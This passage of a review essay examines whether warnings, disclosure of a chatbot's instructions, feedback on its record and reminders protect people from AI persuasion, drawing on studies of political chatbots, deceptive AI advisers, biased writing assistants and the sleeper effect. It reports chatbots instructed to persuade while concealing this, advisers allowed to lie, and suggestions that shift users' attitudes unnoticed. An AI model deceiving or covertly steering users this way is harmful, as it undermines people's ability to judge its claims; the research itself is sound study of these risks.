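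The subject of the conversation may matter more. People judging a housing policy have to rely on the chatbot to mention the policy's main drawbacks, so a warning about one-sidedness is highly relevant. The warning is less relevant to someone who thinks the moon landing was staged because the flag seemed to wave in a photograph. The chatbot can explain that a rod along the top edge held the flag out, which accounts for the photograph equally well whether or not the chatbot is meant to change anyone's mind. Orchinik and Rand also suggest that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs than on political attitudes.

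But warnings can protect false factual beliefs too. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) studied 2,144 Americans who each held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1, instructed to stay truthful, argued against the belief. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, and saw a photo of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the misconception fell by 0.86 points among participants who saw the warning and 1.20 among those who didn't. The test is imperfect because the warning was about political bias rather than an instruction to persuade, and because economic beliefs are more political than beliefs about the moon landing. Still, the result suggests that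 a factual subject alone can't explain why warnings had a weak effect for conspiracy theories.

| Experiment | Subject | What the warning revealed | Reduction in belief change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | British policies | The chatbot's instructions, its side and its concealment | About 50% |
| Orchinik and Rand | American politics | People can prompt AI to persuade, and it may be one-sided | 48% |
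| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Economic misconceptions | The AI's training data favour the opposing party | 28% |
| Costello and colleagues | Conspiracy theories | The AI will try to change your mind | About 16%, possibly none |

The wording probably matters as well. The notice in the conspiracy experiment disclosed only the chatbot's aim to persuade, and the same instructions called the AI "neutral and non-judgmental". A doctor who says she will try to talk you out of smoking has given you no reason to doubt her. An aim to persuade is a reason for doubt only if the speaker would have argued the same way whatever the truth. Participants could also have worked out the aim from the chatbot's first reply, which disputed their theory. The notice therefore added little to what they would soon have learned, and the persuasion knowledge model predicts that such a notice will have little effect.

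The British card, by contrast, revealed that the chatbot had been instructed to support a fixed position and to hide this. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't say which part of the card worked, because everyone in that group saw all of it. But the American warning had a similar effect without mentioning concealment, so mentioning it may not be essential. I suspect a warning works when it gives people a reason to think the chatbot is leaving something out. To separate the effect of the wording from that of the subject, researchers would have to test each kind of warning on both political and factual questions.

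### When the AI doesn't seem to be arguing

In all these experiments, the chatbot openly argued for a position. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues studied a less obvious form of influence in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026). In two experiments, 2,582 participants wrote about social issues while an AI suggested how to continue their text. The suggestions favoured one side, and the participants' attitudes moved towards it.

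Warnings did not prevent this. Naaman told Scientific American that the researchers had warned people about the AI's bias before and after the task, and that "nothing helped". Most participants didn't notice a bias. According to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*, three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced".

Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports the researchers' explanation that users end up writing the biased view themselves, which can change their own attitudes. The suggestions also influenced people more than ready-made arguments did. However, Science News Explores reports that the AI influenced even people who saw the suggestions but used none of them, which this explanation can't account for.

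The older research on distraction suggests another possible explanation. If people resist persuasion by thinking of objections, they need spare attention and an argument to object to. Someone writing a paragraph has little spare attention, and half a sentence of suggested text hardly looks like an argument. This would explain why a warning can work in a debate with a chatbot but fail in a word processor, though nobody seems to have tested it.

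The warning may again have failed partly because of its wording. Science News Explores compares it to OpenAI's standard notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes". Mistakes could go in any direction, so such a notice gives people no reason to suspect that every suggestion leans the same way. But Naaman says the researchers told people that the AI was biased, which makes the failure harder to explain by wording alone.

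### Do warnings make people more discerning?

In the British results, the warning halved the chatbot's influence, but it seems to have made people discount what the chatbot said in general rather than filter out particular claims. An automated check rated 95.7% of the chatbot's 12,681 factual claims as accurate, so the warning mostly reduced the influence of accurate information. The warning also reduced the estimated shift on all 60 policies, whether they appealed more to Labour or to Conservative voters. This uniformity is weaker evidence than it seems, because the statistical model pulls the estimates for individual policies towards the average.

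Even so, a smaller shift may have been the better response. Accurate facts can mislead when they are chosen to favour one side, and the experiment didn't measure how far a well-informed person's view should have shifted. When a chatbot has been told to support the policy, people reason well if they give its word alone no weight, even if they can't tell which of its facts are accurate.

The economic experiment is a clearer example of how a warning can do harm, because the chatbot was arguing for the view that most economists hold. Among people who had strongly agreed with a misconception, 34.4% completely reversed their view without a warning, compared with 22.1% after the stronger of two warnings about party bias. DiGiuseppe and Robison told Democrats that the chatbot's training data leaned Republican and told Republicans that it leaned Democratic. These claims can't both be true, yet the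 warnings reduced persuasion in both parties, with no significant difference between the parties. Evidently a false warning can also work, so people could use one to make others ignore an accurate source.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* provides better evidence of discernment. It reports three experiments on classification tasks where the AI made systematic errors. In the first two, participants who learned the AI's error rate or read a general warning made fewer mistakes and followed its biased advice less. In the third, participants who read a general warning still followed the AI's wrong suggestions, but they repeated its errors less when they later worked alone. These participants became more accurate, not just more suspicious. However, they had learned that the AI could make mistakes, not that it had a motive, and the cases they classified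 had right answers, so it is hard to say how much of this would apply to an argument about housing.

An intent warning might also help people tell chatbots apart, even if it doesn't help them tell one claim from another. If only chatbots with instructions to persuade carried a warning, and it halved their influence, people would give more weight to honest chatbots than to partisan ones. A general warning can't do this because it applies equally to both. Orchinik and Rand tested their warning only on chatbots that had instructions to persuade, so it might reduce an honest chatbot's influence just as much. They acknowledge this and call for research on whether warnings can reduce manipulation while preserving the benefits of accurate AI.

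### How long warnings last, and who would give them

Researchers know very little about how long the protection lasts. The political experiments measured attitudes right after a single conversation. In the older research, Wood and Quinn found only one usable set of measurements taken as long as two weeks later. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that the effect may weaken as people get used to the notice. This would be a particular problem for a general warning, which would have to appear in every conversation, including the many where it isn't needed.

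A specific warning has to come from someone who knows the chatbot's instructions and is willing to reveal them, and political campaigns have good reasons not to. In the British experiment, disclosure halved the chatbot's influence and damaged the campaign's reputation. Participants who saw the intent warning found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for it, although the chatbot had the same instructions in every group. Voluntary disclosure would therefore put honest campaigns at a disadvantage to secretive ones.

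Users also can't count on the chatbot to disclose its purpose. In the 1,500 British conversations, the researchers found only one in which it revealed its assigned strategy. In another five, it declined to persuade and offered a neutral comparison instead.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that lawmakers look to the EU's rules on political advertising, Regulation 2024/900. These rules don't cover chatbots, but they say political advertisements must be labelled as such, name their sponsors, and explain any targeting that uses personal data. The two researchers want any similar rule for chatbots to be binding and open to audit, because otherwise an operator could describe a partisan chatbot as a neutral guide.

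An auditor could compare the stated purpose with the written instructions. This would work less well if the bias came from a model's training, because there might be no instruction to find. But a school or a newspaper can give a general warning without knowing anything about the particular chatbot.

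## Can people learn from experience when to distrust a chatbot?

Labels and warnings reach people before a conversation starts, but most people also have experience with the chatbots they use. Experience strongly affects how much we rely on what other people tell us. If a friend's restaurant tips keep disappointing you, she will have less influence over where you eat, even if nobody has warned you about her taste.

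Psychologists study this with judge–adviser experiments, in which a participant makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and may then revise. The weight of advice measures how far the participant moves toward the adviser's estimate. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes one such experiment, which Yaniv and Kleinberger published in 2000. They paired people answering general-knowledge questions with either a good or a poor adviser. Participants could judge the adviser only by comparing its answers with the correct ones. Participants gave the poor adviser's estimates a weight of 0.26 and the good adviser's 0.52.

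### How people treated algorithms before chatbots

Early research on machine advisers suggested that people are too quick to distrust them after seeing them make mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, had participants forecast how well business students would do, or how many airline passengers each American state would have. Participants then chose whether a person's forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their bonus. Those who had first watched the model make forecasts, including some misses, were less likely to choose it. Among those who saw the model and the human side by side, 83% saw the model do better, but this group was also less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform. Watching a human make larger errors barely reduced confidence in the human.

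Many later writers cited this as proof that people dislike algorithms in general. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the opposite. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then saw the advice "163 pounds", which was one pound off. People gave this advice a weight of 0.45 when told it came from an algorithm, compared with 0.30 when told it came from other people.

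The two results conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the earlier experiments who had not seen the model's performance mostly preferred it to a human. People trusted the model at first and withdrew that trust when they saw it make mistakes. More recent summaries also find no fixed attitude. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from two decades of experiments and found a small average aversion to AI (0.21 standard deviations), which varied with the subject and with what the researchers called the AI.

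### Five conversations with an adviser

Unlike these statistical models, a chatbot can defend its advice. Jones and colleagues tested whether people still learn from an adviser's record when the adviser can argue. They asked questions with definite answers that often surprise people. For example, when a car accelerates, does a helium balloon inside it move forwards or backwards? (It moves forwards.) In the first experiment, participants got 49% of the questions right on their own, about as many as they would have by guessing.

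Each participant then discussed five questions with "an adviser". In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to lie. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. Regardless of how often it was right, it agreed with the participant in two of those conversations and disagreed in the other two. In the fifth, it always disagreed, and the table shows how many people adopted its answer.

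| Experiment | Participant's first answer to the last question | Feedback after each conversation? | Adviser had been always right | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | Confident and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | Confident, right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
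| 4, human adviser | Confident, right or wrong | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after every conversation, and the adviser's record mattered. In the second, 128 students had the same conversations without learning the answers, and the record made no difference. The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, and found the same contrast. Without feedback, students couldn't tell the good adviser from the bad one. The gap between 48% and 38% in the table could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that they preferred the bad adviser.

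Even with feedback, the learning was incomplete. When there are only two options, an adviser who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right, because the other option must be correct. After the adviser had been wrong four times out of four, a fifth disagreement should have made students more confident in their own answers. In the first experiment, 61% still switched to the adviser's answer. The researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, since these students had been unsure. In the third experiment, 21% switched when the discredited adviser disagreed with them, which was not clearly above the roughly 3% expected by chance.

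In the third experiment, every adviser argued for a wrong answer in the last conversation, against a correct answer in which participants had 95% confidence on average. Among participants who had learned that their adviser was right all four previous times, 67% gave up the correct answer, compared with 38% of those who had not learned how good its record was. Feedback protected people from a consistently bad source but made them more likely to accept a good source's mistake.

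Seeing an adviser's bad record also didn't make people better at telling its true claims from its false ones. In the first experiment, the last piece of advice was correct for about half the participants. Those with a discredited adviser moved less towards its answer than those with a reliable one, and the difference was larger when the answer was true. This result appeared in participants' confidence but not in how often they switched answers, and it is based on 76 people. It suggests that distrust based on a record leads people to discount everything the source says, although it still helps them choose between sources.

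### Hints and human advisers

Part of a chatbot's influence might come from people learning whether its answers are a good or bad clue, which they could do without any conversation. To test this, Jones and colleagues gave half the participants in the third experiment a single line stating which answer was correct, attributed to an AI assistant, with no reasons and no chance to reply.

In the last round, these hints persuaded 17% of people, while conversations persuaded 42%. When people got feedback, hints from a source that had always been right persuaded 25% of them, and hints from one that had always been wrong persuaded 6%. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. So people learned about the hints much as they learned about the conversations. Conversation made the adviser more persuasive, but there was no solid evidence that it helped people judge how reliable the adviser was.

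In the fourth experiment, the researchers switched to GPT-5 and recruited adults online, pairing some of them with another participant instead of the chatbot. The human advisers also had to argue for assigned answers, often against their own opinion. When the adviser disagreed with the person in their first conversation, the chatbot won people over 83% of the time and the humans 50%. A good record then helped the chatbot much more than it helped the humans. One reason may be that humans often explained correct answers badly. When arguing for correct answers, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, such as that Mount Everest "isn't even a mile tall", compared with about 5% for the chatbot.

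The researchers hadn't told participants what kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those with the chatbot recognised it as an AI. Most people were therefore following advice they knew came from an AI.

### What participants thought of the advisers afterwards

At the end, participants rated their adviser on several seven-point scales. In the first experiment, the group whose adviser had always been wrong rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at 2.5, compared with 4.1 in the group whose adviser had always been right. Those with the always-wrong adviser also thought it had made many more errors (5.6 against 3.0), even though 61% of them had just adopted its answer.

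Low ratings and continued reliance therefore occurred in the same group, as they did among the students who called AI "terrible at math" and used it anyway. But participants gave the ratings after the last conversation and its feedback, so some will have rated the adviser lower because it had just misled them again. A group average also can't show whether the people who gave the lowest ratings were the ones who had switched.

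The second experiment avoids the first of these problems, because nobody learned any answers. Participants still judged that the consistently right adviser had made fewer errors, rating it 3.0 and the other two 4.0. Yet all three advisers persuaded about nine in ten people in the last conversation. The third experiment's results were more mixed. Without feedback, participants rated the bad adviser as more deceptive and less persuasive, but didn't think it had made more errors.

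Participants were also poor at working out why an adviser was wrong. Those who had the always-wrong adviser in the first experiment rated honest mistakes (5.7) and instructions to mislead them (5.9) as about equally likely. This matters because someone who suspects an honest mistake might ask the chatbot to check its work, which is useless if it has been told to defend the wrong answer.

### Do true claims persuade better than false ones?

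Jones and colleagues found that people resisted a chatbot more often when it was wrong, but only under certain conditions, and that their trust in it didn't fall. They had expected roughly that people could learn to distrust a chatbot without feedback, because false claims would be harder to defend and people would notice that they kept resisting them.

To test the first step, the researchers pooled conversations in which the chatbot's past record could not have influenced the result. When the chatbot disagreed with people, it persuaded them 81% of the time if its answer was true and 71% if it was false. Almost all of this difference came from people who had been confident in their own answers. The researchers estimate that a true answer was about one percentage point more likely than a false one to persuade someone who began with 50% confidence, and about 17 points more likely to persuade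 someone who began with 90%. Confidence made people much harder to persuade when their own answers were correct, but only slightly harder when their answers were wrong.

Some of the advantage for truth came from the chatbot's own concessions. It conceded in 8% of the conversations where it was defending a falsehood, but in only one of 1,467 where it was defending the truth. In one question, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10. When the chatbot had to argue that the jar was half full on day 5, it conceded more than half the time. Without such concessions, the overall advantage for truth falls just short of statistical significance, though the link with confidence remains.

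In the last conversation, human advisers succeeded 33% of the time with false claims and 65% with true ones. They were worst at defending falsehoods when they had given the correct answer earlier. GPT-5 succeeded 63% of the time with false claims and 78% with true ones. The gap between humans and the chatbot could be due to chance. If it is real, people listening to a chatbot lack a clue they have with other people, who tend to argue badly for things they don't believe.

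Without feedback, people who resisted an adviser's false claims didn't learn to distrust the adviser. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, when people disagreed with the always-wrong adviser, they ended up accepting its answer only 53% of the time, compared with 83% for the always-right one. In the fifth, on a question they were unsure about, they followed both advisers equally often. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

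People who said they had studied physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade on questions in those fields, but people who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade.

### Why feedback is the missing input

A wrong answer from a chatbot rarely looks wrong. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 sometimes had to argue for the true claim that a billiard ball has a rougher surface than the Earth would have if it were that small. It repeatedly gave Everest's height at that scale as about 0.15 millimetres, but the correct figure is about 0.04. A reader would have to do the calculation to find the mistake, and someone who could do it wouldn't have needed to ask the chatbot.

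When people can't check answers, the main evidence they have about an adviser is how often it agrees with them. This can be a reasonable guide. Suppose a listener answers two-option questions correctly with probability *p*, an adviser does so with probability *a*, and their errors are independent. They will then agree with probability

(*p* × *a*) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *a*)

A listener who is right 71% of the time will agree with an 80%-accurate adviser on about 63% of questions, and with a 60%-accurate adviser on about 54%. Over enough questions, that difference is noticeable. But a listener who is right half the time will agree with any adviser on half the questions. The students were right 49% of the time, and the researchers had fixed the rate of agreement at half anyway, so the students couldn't use agreement to judge how accurate an adviser was.

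*Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) reports nine experiments in which 360 participants got to know two computerised advisers and then chose which to consult. When participants judged which of two boxes held more dots, with no feedback, they chose the more accurate adviser 57% of the time, so they learned a little from experience alone. But they also preferred whichever adviser agreed with them more, even when the two were equally accurate. In a task about historical dates, one adviser gave answers close to the truth and the other gave answers close to the participant's own guess. People who had received feedback chose the accurate adviser 83% of the time, while those who hadn't were evenly split. A chatbot that tends to agree with its users could therefore gain a good reputation without being accurate.

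However, feedback doesn't guarantee that people will use advice well. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), 89 people judged the direction of moving dots with help from seven artificial advisers and saw the right answer after every trial. They adjusted to each adviser's quality but still gave their own judgement too much weight, especially when the adviser was good. This continued even when the researchers described each adviser's accuracy in advance, so publishing a chatbot's track record might not be enough to correct how people use it.

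These participants trusted too little, unlike the students, who trusted too much. The form of the advice may explain the difference. The artificial advisers showed only an answer and a confidence level, similar to the bare hints, which people also mostly ignored.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in chatbots starts high and is lost rather than gained. The evidence that trust can fall is clear. In the first experiment, an adviser that was right half the time won 77% of its disagreements in the first conversation but only 54% in the fourth. The evidence that trust doesn't grow is weaker. In the fourth experiment, a chatbot with a perfect record won 90% of its disagreements in last conversations, up from 83% in first conversations, a rise that could have been due to chance. But the starting figure was probably inflated, because by design about three-quarters of the answers the chatbot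 defended in first conversations were true, compared with half in last conversations. In a fairer comparison that wasn't planned in advance, a good record raised its success rate from 74% to 90%.

### How far the results carry

The finding that people can't learn without feedback comes from the second and third experiments, which tested only undergraduates at one American university. The fourth experiment tested a broader group of adults, averaging 37 years old, but gave all of them feedback. Nobody earned anything for a correct answer, and the average conversation in the first experiment lasted just over a minute. People might think harder with money or health at stake, and they might learn more over months of use than participants did in five short chats.

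The researchers also chose difficult questions on which intuition often misleads. Participants were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence. People whose confident beliefs about a subject are mostly right would notice sooner that a chatbot that kept contradicting them was unreliable. In this respect, the experiments probably understate how well people can detect a bad adviser.

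In another respect the task was unusually easy, because real chatbots are seldom wrong every time. Suppose one chatbot is right 95% of the time and another 90%, so the second makes twice as many errors. If a user checks 20 answers from each, the better one has a 36% chance of making no errors and the worse one 12%. Many users would see no difference between them, or would see the better one make a mistake first.

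### Where everyday use provides feedback

Some tasks reveal a chatbot's mistakes almost at once, as when its code crashes, its spreadsheet formula returns an error, or a museum it said was open on Mondays turns out to be closed. Even these tasks reveal only some mistakes, since a program can run without crashing and still calculate the wrong thing.

On many other topics, as Jones and colleagues point out, people learn whether the chatbot was right only after a long delay, can't separate its effect from other causes, or never find out. Financial and dietary advice may take years to prove good or bad. A job application might be rejected because of the chatbot's cover letter or because another candidate was stronger. Questions about history, politics or a quarrel with a friend may never be settled. People also mostly ask chatbots about things they don't already know.

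People often take both kinds of question to the same chatbot. If it has fixed their code all week, they have good evidence that it can fix code but very little about whether it describes a housing policy fairly. The experiments didn't test whether trust carries over from one subject to another in this way. But their questions ranged from physics to plane crashes, and a good record on four of them led many people to abandon a correct answer to the fifth.

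## Does distrust fade once the source is forgotten?

Almost all the experiments so far measured belief within minutes, while participants still had the label, the warning or the adviser's mistakes fresh in their minds. But people often use information long after they hear it. A voter might learn that a campaign runs a chatbot, discount what it says about rent control, and three weeks later remember the argument but not where it came from. People who remember a claim but forget why they doubted it may stop discounting it.

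### The sleeper effect

During the Second World War, the psychologist Carl Hovland and colleagues showed American soldiers an army propaganda film. The difference in opinion between soldiers who had seen it and those who hadn't was larger after nine weeks than after five days. Hovland's group called this delayed increase in persuasion the sleeper effect. They suspected that the soldiers had discounted the film as propaganda, then forgotten where the ideas came from. They couldn't test this explanation because all the soldiers who saw the film were shown it by the same source.

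In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) had Yale students read four short articles and varied the supposed author or publication named at the end of each. One article discussed whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine. Some students saw it credited to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class considered trustworthy, and others to the Soviet newspaper Pravda, which 1% considered trustworthy. The students gave their opinions before reading, immediately afterwards and four weeks later. The table shows the percentage of cases in which opinion moved towards the article, minus the percentage in which it moved away.

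| Source | Immediately after reading | Four weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 23% | 12% |
| Distrusted | 7% | 14% |

Students learned the facts equally well from trusted and distrusted sources, and after four weeks they had forgotten about the same amount from each. Hovland and Weiss inferred that distrust had made students resist the conclusions, and that this resistance faded faster than their memory of the content. Students had no such resistance to a trusted source, so forgetting the content weakened its effect on their opinions.

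However, among students who had disagreed with a distrusted source, 55% could still name it after four weeks. Hovland and Weiss proposed that distrust may stop affecting people's opinions once they no longer think of the source when the subject comes up. Someone could correctly name Pravda if asked who wrote the submarine article, but not think of it when asked about submarines.

Only 61 students attended all three sessions of the experiment. It also had no control group that read nothing, so it can't show how much opinions would have drifted without the reading.

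### When distrust fades faster than the message

Later researchers often failed to reproduce the effect, and a 1973 review advised them to assume it didn't exist. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 sets of results to find out when the effect occurs. In the paper, a "discounting cue" is anything that gives people a reason to doubt a message, such as a distrusted source or a note saying the conclusion is false.

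A sleeper effect can be absolute or relative. In an absolute sleeper effect, people given a reason to doubt a message come to agree with it more over time, and their agreement rises more than that of people who never saw it. In a relative one, their agreement only holds up better than that of people given a reason to trust the message. On average, the results showed only the relative effect. Agreement fell by 0.21 standard deviations among people given a reason to trust the message and rose by 0.08 among those given a reason to doubt it, but it also rose by 0.08 among people who never saw the message.

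The absolute version appeared under narrower conditions. The message had to be persuasive on its own, and the cue had to cancel most of its effect at first. If the message persuaded people despite the cue, there was little suppressed effect left to emerge later. The cue then had to lose its influence faster than the message. This happened mainly when the cue came after the message and people had good reason or opportunity to think about the message, for example because the subject affected them. Under these conditions, agreement rose by about 0.25 standard deviations. It did not reliably increase when the cue came first.

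One explanation for why order matters is that people remember what they learn first for longer. Memory for the cue seems to matter too. In the 11 sets of results that recorded it, the sleeper effect was larger when fewer people remembered the cue.

This is mildly reassuring about chatbot warnings, which usually appear before the conversation. A warned person who thinks of objections during the chat may remember them later. The risk is greater when people find out afterwards, for instance when a newspaper reveals that a chatbot they used last week was working for a campaign. But most of the older experiments had students read a page or two of text, which might leave different memories than a conversation would, and the typical group that received a cue had only 27 people.

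### When people remember the warning but use the claim anyway

Distrust can also fail to filter information even when it hasn't faded. In the continued influence effect, people keep relying on information after learning that it is false, even when they remember and accept the correction. The effect can appear within minutes, so forgetting doesn't explain it.

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed Americans a video of a fictional local official, John Carter, admitting he had taken a bribe. In their first experiment, they warned viewers beforehand that the video was a deepfake. Of the 52 people who saw this warning and agreed that the video was fake, 54% still concluded from the video's content that Carter was guilty. In a comparison group, the sound of a slot machine drowned out the incriminating words,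 and only 12% reached that conclusion.

The warning did help, removing just over 60% of the video's effect in a second experiment. Average ratings of Carter's guilt, on a scale from −3 to 3, were 2.14 without a warning, 0.62 with one, and −0.29 in the comparison group. Part of the remaining effect may come from the set-up. Carter existed only in the experiment, so some participants may have accepted the confession as part of the story, as they would a character's crime in a film. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

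*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in two experiments with 1,250 people each. A deepfake video showed a witness accusing a politician of a hit-and-run. Viewers who were warned about the video still thought the politician more likely to be guilty than people who saw no video did, even when a voiceover said that the witness had fraud convictions. A possible explanation is that people dislike gaps in their mental account of an event. Rejecting the accusation leaves them with no other suspect, so they may keep suspecting the politician. The warning also said only that the content was "likely to be false", so some suspicion wasn't unreasonable.

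The same thing can happen with text, where the gap between trust and influence is especially clear. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) had people read a one-sided article by ChatGPT claiming that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. Some first read an explanation of why AI systems produce biased and false statements. This lowered their trust in AI-generated information but didn't significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. In a second experiment, correcting the article's claims afterwards did reduce its influence, but only the explanation and correction together eliminated it.

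Discrediting a source can work when the criticism is more specific. *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation* (Ecker, Prike and colleagues, 2024) found that people relied less on misinformation after learning that its source had a conflict of interest or a poor record. This fits the evidence that telling people about a chatbot's purpose protects them better than telling them it is an AI.

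### Do people remember which ideas came from an AI?

A reminder that AI makes mistakes is of little use to people who think a chatbot's idea was their own. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested how often people misremember the source of an idea. They asked 184 people for solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean. Participants came up with some ideas alone and took others from a chatbot, then wrote a sentence about each idea, with or without the chatbot. About a week later, they saw the sentences again and had to identify the source of each idea and each sentence. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the study was about memory.

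| Who supplied the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Correct about the idea's source | Confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92% | 85 |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64% | 80 |
| Chatbot | Participant | 38% | 80 |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79% | 79 |

When people had put the chatbot's idea into their own words, they correctly identified whose idea it was less often than chance would predict. Most claimed it as their own, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right. The test may have encouraged this mistake, because it showed people their own sentence and asked about the idea behind it. But someone rereading their own report or essay would be misled in the same way.

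This might help explain why biased writing assistants are so hard to guard against. People who work a suggestion into their own paragraph may later remember it as their own opinion, which they have no reason to distrust. However, Zindulka and colleagues measured memory, not belief, and people can forget where an idea came from without believing it any more strongly. Their chatbot also wasn't set up to persuade anyone, and nobody had warned participants against it.

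### How long does chatbot persuasion last?

Follow-up studies differ widely on how much of a chatbot's persuasive effect lasts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a large British study of political persuasion, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), chatbots initially moved people's policy views by about 12.9 points more than a neutral chat did, and 1.9 points, or about a seventh, remained at a later follow-up. An effect on charitable donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

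Other effects last longer. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), guided conversations with an AI made people more willing to accept that they might be wrong, and the effect was virtually unchanged two weeks later. The conversations dealt with how people regard their opinions in general, so the result is weak evidence of how long they would keep a new view on housing.

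*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports the result that looks most like a sleeper effect. Chatbots persuaded people to judge moral offences more leniently or more strictly, and the effect was larger after at least two weeks than immediately afterwards. But a sleeper effect requires an initial reason for doubt that later weakens, and the researchers don't attribute the growth to fading distrust. They suggest that the effect lasted because the chatbots tailored their arguments well. People might also have kept thinking about the question, or the increase might be partly due to chance.

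None of these studies shows that distrust wears off. People can stay persuaded because they still find the argument good, even if they have forgotten its source. To show a sleeper effect, researchers have to give some people a reason to distrust the chatbot, check that this reduces persuasion at first, and then see whether the reduction disappears over time.

### The test that is missing

No published experiment appears to have done this with a chatbot. The British experiment on disclosing a chatbot's instructions already has the right first half, because its warning cut the average shift from 12.6 points to 6.3. The researchers would only need to ask the same people again a month later. If 40% of the unwarned group's shift survived, as in the earlier British study, the results might look like this:

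| | Immediately | After a month |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 12.6 | 5.0 |
| Warning keeps its full effect | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| Warning loses its effect | 6.3 | 5.0 |

In the bottom row, the warning no longer protects anyone, yet the average shift has fallen from 6.3 points to 5.0. Researchers who looked only for rising belief would miss this loss of protection. An absolute sleeper effect, with the warned group ending above 6.3, is unlikely when persuasion fades this quickly. A relative sleeper effect is more plausible and would matter just as much to someone relying on the warning. As persuasion fades, the gap in points would shrink even if the warning kept working, so researchers should compare the proportion of the initial shift that each group retains.

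A good test would warn some people before the conversation and others after it, and include a group that chats about something unrelated. At the follow-up, participants would rate the policy before answering any questions about the chatbot, because those questions would remind them of it. The test would also have to be large. With roughly 500 people per group, the British researchers could estimate the warning's immediate effect to within about 2.4 points. Reliably detecting a remaining gap of 2.5 points would take at least twice as many people, plus extra to replace dropouts.

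### Would reminders work better than warnings?

According to the Psychology Wiki, the sleeper effect vanished when Hovland's group reminded the audience several weeks later who had presented the message. This suggests that people could still use their distrust once they were reminded of the source. But this is one old finding about human speakers, and nobody seems to have tried the reminder with chatbots. A chatbot experiment with two ratings could easily test it by repeating the initial warning to half the participants just before the second rating.

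A warning at the start lets people think of objections while they listen, which a reminder a month later can't do. A reminder probably helps most when people learned about the chatbot's purpose only afterwards, or when they have mixed up its ideas with their own.

Reminding people where a belief came from is difficult in practice because someone has to know the source. A voter in the polling booth won't get that reminder from a chatbot, but a word processor can keep a record of what an AI contributed to a text. Zindulka and colleagues describe a research tool called HaLLMark that stores a writer's prompts and the AI's contributions so that the writer can check them before submitting the text.

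Reminders would do much less to reduce continued influence. The people who called John Carter guilty knew the video was fake when they answered, so telling them again would add little. They may need a correction of the claim itself, ideally with an alternative explanation. Reviving distrust is also not always good. If a chatbot has accurately explained why a conspiracy theory is false, a reminder to distrust AI could bring back some of the old belief.

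## Why can an argument persuade when its speaker is not trusted?

When people tell you something, they usually expect you to believe it because they said it, but when they give you an argument, they expect you to believe the conclusion because the reasons support it. The philosopher Paul Grice pointed out this difference in 1969, as an awkward exception to his own theory of meaning.

Sperber and colleagues explain the theory with a seashell. If a friend shows you a shell in her pocket, you believe it is there because you have seen it, but if she only tells you about it, you rely on her word. Grice thought that this reliance was part of what it is for a speaker to mean something. But someone who sets out a proof also means its conclusion, and doesn't want anybody to accept it on her say-so. Grice wrote, "The premises, not trust in U, are supposed to do the work", where U is the speaker.

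Grice mentioned the problem in passing but didn't solve it. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson later suggested that telling and showing lie on a continuum, and that a person who argues does both. She tells the listener the premises and shows that the conclusion follows from them. Occasionally the speaker's reliability makes no difference, as with a logical proof or a sentence in fluent French claiming that the speaker knows some French.

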